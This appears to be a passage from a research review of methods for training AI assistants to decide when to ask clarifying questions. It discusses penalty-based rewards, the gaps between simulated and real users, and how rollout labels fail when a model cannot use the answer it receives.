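Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, turned a collection of shopping dialogues into a game with an explicit penalty for asking. A customer refers to an item, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the assistant has to identify it from a list of candidates. The assistant can ask up to three questions about features such as brand, price or position. A correct final answer adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

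An assistant that is right with probability *p* earns an average reward of 2*p* − 1 by answering at once. Asking one question that settles the matter earns 0.9. The reward therefore favors asking unless the assistant is already at least 95% sure of its answer.

Even so, an untrained Qwen2.5 7B earned 0.486 per dialogue, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking. It asked in 52% of the dialogues that needed no question and failed to ask in 74% of those that did. It identified the right item about as often as it did without questions, so most of the loss came from penalties for questions that didn't help. Most of these were offers to help with something else or add an item to the cart, not clarifying questions. The prompt told the model only to act as a shopping assistant, so these results show its default behavior rather than how well it could play the game.

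Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, uses a fixed model to write a possible question and a possible answer at each turn. A second component tracks which candidates are still possible and chooses whether to ask the question or give the answer. This component receives an estimate of how much the question is likely to narrow the list of candidates, but unlike CIGAsk, BACE doesn't reward information. It trains the component only on the final score minus the penalties.

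BACE scored 0.940, and a model that only imitated a perfect player scored 0.938, so learning from results helped very little overall. In the 48 hardest dialogues, BACE found the right item with the ideal number of questions 27 times, compared with 23 for the imitation model. More than 99% of BACE's decisions followed a simple rule of continuing to ask while more than one candidate remained. A real assistant couldn't apply this rule as easily, because it has no list of everything the user might mean.

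### Simulated users and real ones

All these rewards depend on a simulated user, and most simulators have far more information than real users do. CollabLLM gave its simulator the finished article that the simulated user was supposed to want, and instructed it to keep its messages short but provide the necessary details whenever the assistant asked for them. A person with only a rough idea for an essay has no finished version to consult when the assistant asks a question about it.

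The simulator also had to compare the assistant's work with the goal before each reply. People are less thorough, and Zheng and colleagues found that people checked recommendations less carefully after answering questions. In a rollout, the simulated user may therefore catch a mistake that a real user would have accepted, which makes the earlier question look better than it was.

A simulator can also leak answers, as Zhang and colleagues' may have done by giving hints. Deng and colleagues warn that if a simulator reveals the goal in response to a vague question, the model learns to ask vague questions. They trained with a strict simulator that gives information only when asked specific, relevant questions. Li and colleagues limit their simulator to 20 words and one detail at a time, and have it push back when a question is too general.

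Strict simulators can make the opposite mistake. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) used a simulated user that says "unknown" whenever its written goal doesn't cover what the assistant asked. In about two-thirds of 518 cases, asking one clarifying question produced no usable information. Questions about the user's city or region failed 75% to 87% of the time. Most real people know which city they are in, so a model trained with this simulator might learn not to ask for a user's location even when it needs it, such as when someone is looking for parking.

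Some questions fail because users can't answer them. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers software tasks, gives the example of asking a user about the internal state of a cache manager. The answer might be useful, but a typical user doesn't know it. A simulator with access to the full technical description could answer anyway, so the reward would encourage more questions like this. The paper therefore includes in the reward whether a user could plausibly answer.

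Unreliable answers from the simulated user also change what a model learns. Li and colleagues repeated their training with weaker simulators. Qwen2.5 7B worked about as well as GPT-4o, but with Qwen2.5 3B as the user, the assistant asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. In eight cases they checked by hand, the 3B simulator's answer matched its goal only once. In one of the other cases, it answered "Research and development" when the intended meaning was sales and administrative expenses.

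Real users are much more reliable than that, but they aren't perfect, as the contradictory answers in the product search experiment showed. If models learn to ask less when answers are unreliable, a model trained with a perfectly reliable simulator will probably ask real people too often. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticize existing tests for assuming cooperative users, and their *ClarifyMT-Bench* simulates six kinds of user response instead. Varied simulators like this could make training more realistic if their mix of responses resembles that of real users.

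Wu and colleagues' work allows a rough check of simulation, because simulated and real users both worked on documents with the same three kinds of assistant. CollabLLM was the most engaging in both settings, but the results for the prompted Llama differed. In simulation, it looked more efficient than the original Llama because it used 12% fewer tokens per conversation, but the times reported for real users imply that they took about 6% longer with it. Token counts, like the word counts in Herlihy and colleagues' tests, leave out much of the burden on the user.

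This comparison covers whole conversations, and it doesn't show whether simulated and real users answer the same clarifying question in the same way. Li and colleagues say human responses remain to be studied, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy note that their scripted user always answers exactly, whereas real people can be vague or wrong. Putting a few hundred of a model's questions to both people and the simulator would cost little and show how often their answers differ. A developer could then adjust the simulator before training on it.

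### When the model can't use the answer

Rollouts score a question by the final result, so a good question gets a bad label if the model then mishandles the user's reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* shows how common this could be. After training, the Llama model asked a clarifying question on 68% of the ambiguous requests, but only 28% of the conversations in which it correctly asked ended with a correct answer. For the Qwen model, the figures were 71% and 18%. If the Llama model could guess right 30% of the time, rollout labels would favor guessing, even if every question was the one a person would have asked.

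Some of these failures came from bad questions that the paper's strict simulator didn't answer, so the figures don't show how often the model misused a good answer. Li and colleagues used the same financial questions and a Qwen model of the same size, and their model reached an F1 of 0.77 on requests it had asked about. The two results aren't directly comparable, because F1 gives partial credit and the 0.77 includes some clear requests, but they suggest that training on the outcomes of conversations can fix much of the problem.

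A task can be too hard for clarifying questions to help much. Deng and colleagues' Qwen3-8B agent succeeded in only 18% of tasks even when it had the customer's complete instructions and nothing left to ask. With incomplete instructions and no questions, it succeeded in 15.4%. Perfect questions would therefore probably add fewer than three percentage points, and the trained questioner already achieved 17.8%. Stronger agents gained more. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, rose from 33.3% to 39.7%.

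Asking too many questions can lower the success rate. When Deng and colleagues forced their system to ask questions, its success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% as they allowed more questions, then leveled off or fell. They suggest that a long exchange distracts the agent from the details that matter. If so, a rollout with too many questions would correctly get a low score, even though no single question was bad.

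Baan and colleagues say that asking is ideal when a direct answer would be wrong, the user can answer the question, and the model can't find the missing information itself but can correctly answer the clarified request. They also found that models sometimes treat a clear request as ambiguous when they lack the knowledge to answer it. A user can't help with that, and a rollout that ends in a wrong answer would rightly count against the question.

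Final success also doesn't show whether a model obtained the information it needed, as Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* points out. A model that diagnoses a hand problem correctly may have guessed after asking irrelevant questions. Huang and colleagues' paired rollouts help identify lucky guesses, because these would succeed about as often without the questions.

Huang and colleagues also collect new labels after each round of training, because a question's value changes as the model improves. A question doesn't help a model that ignores the answer, and can do harm if the model misunderstands it. It becomes more valuable as the model gets better at using answers. Fixed labels would keep training the model to avoid questions that it couldn't use before but now can. In all six settings where they tested it, collecting new labels gave higher average scores than keeping the first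 predictions.
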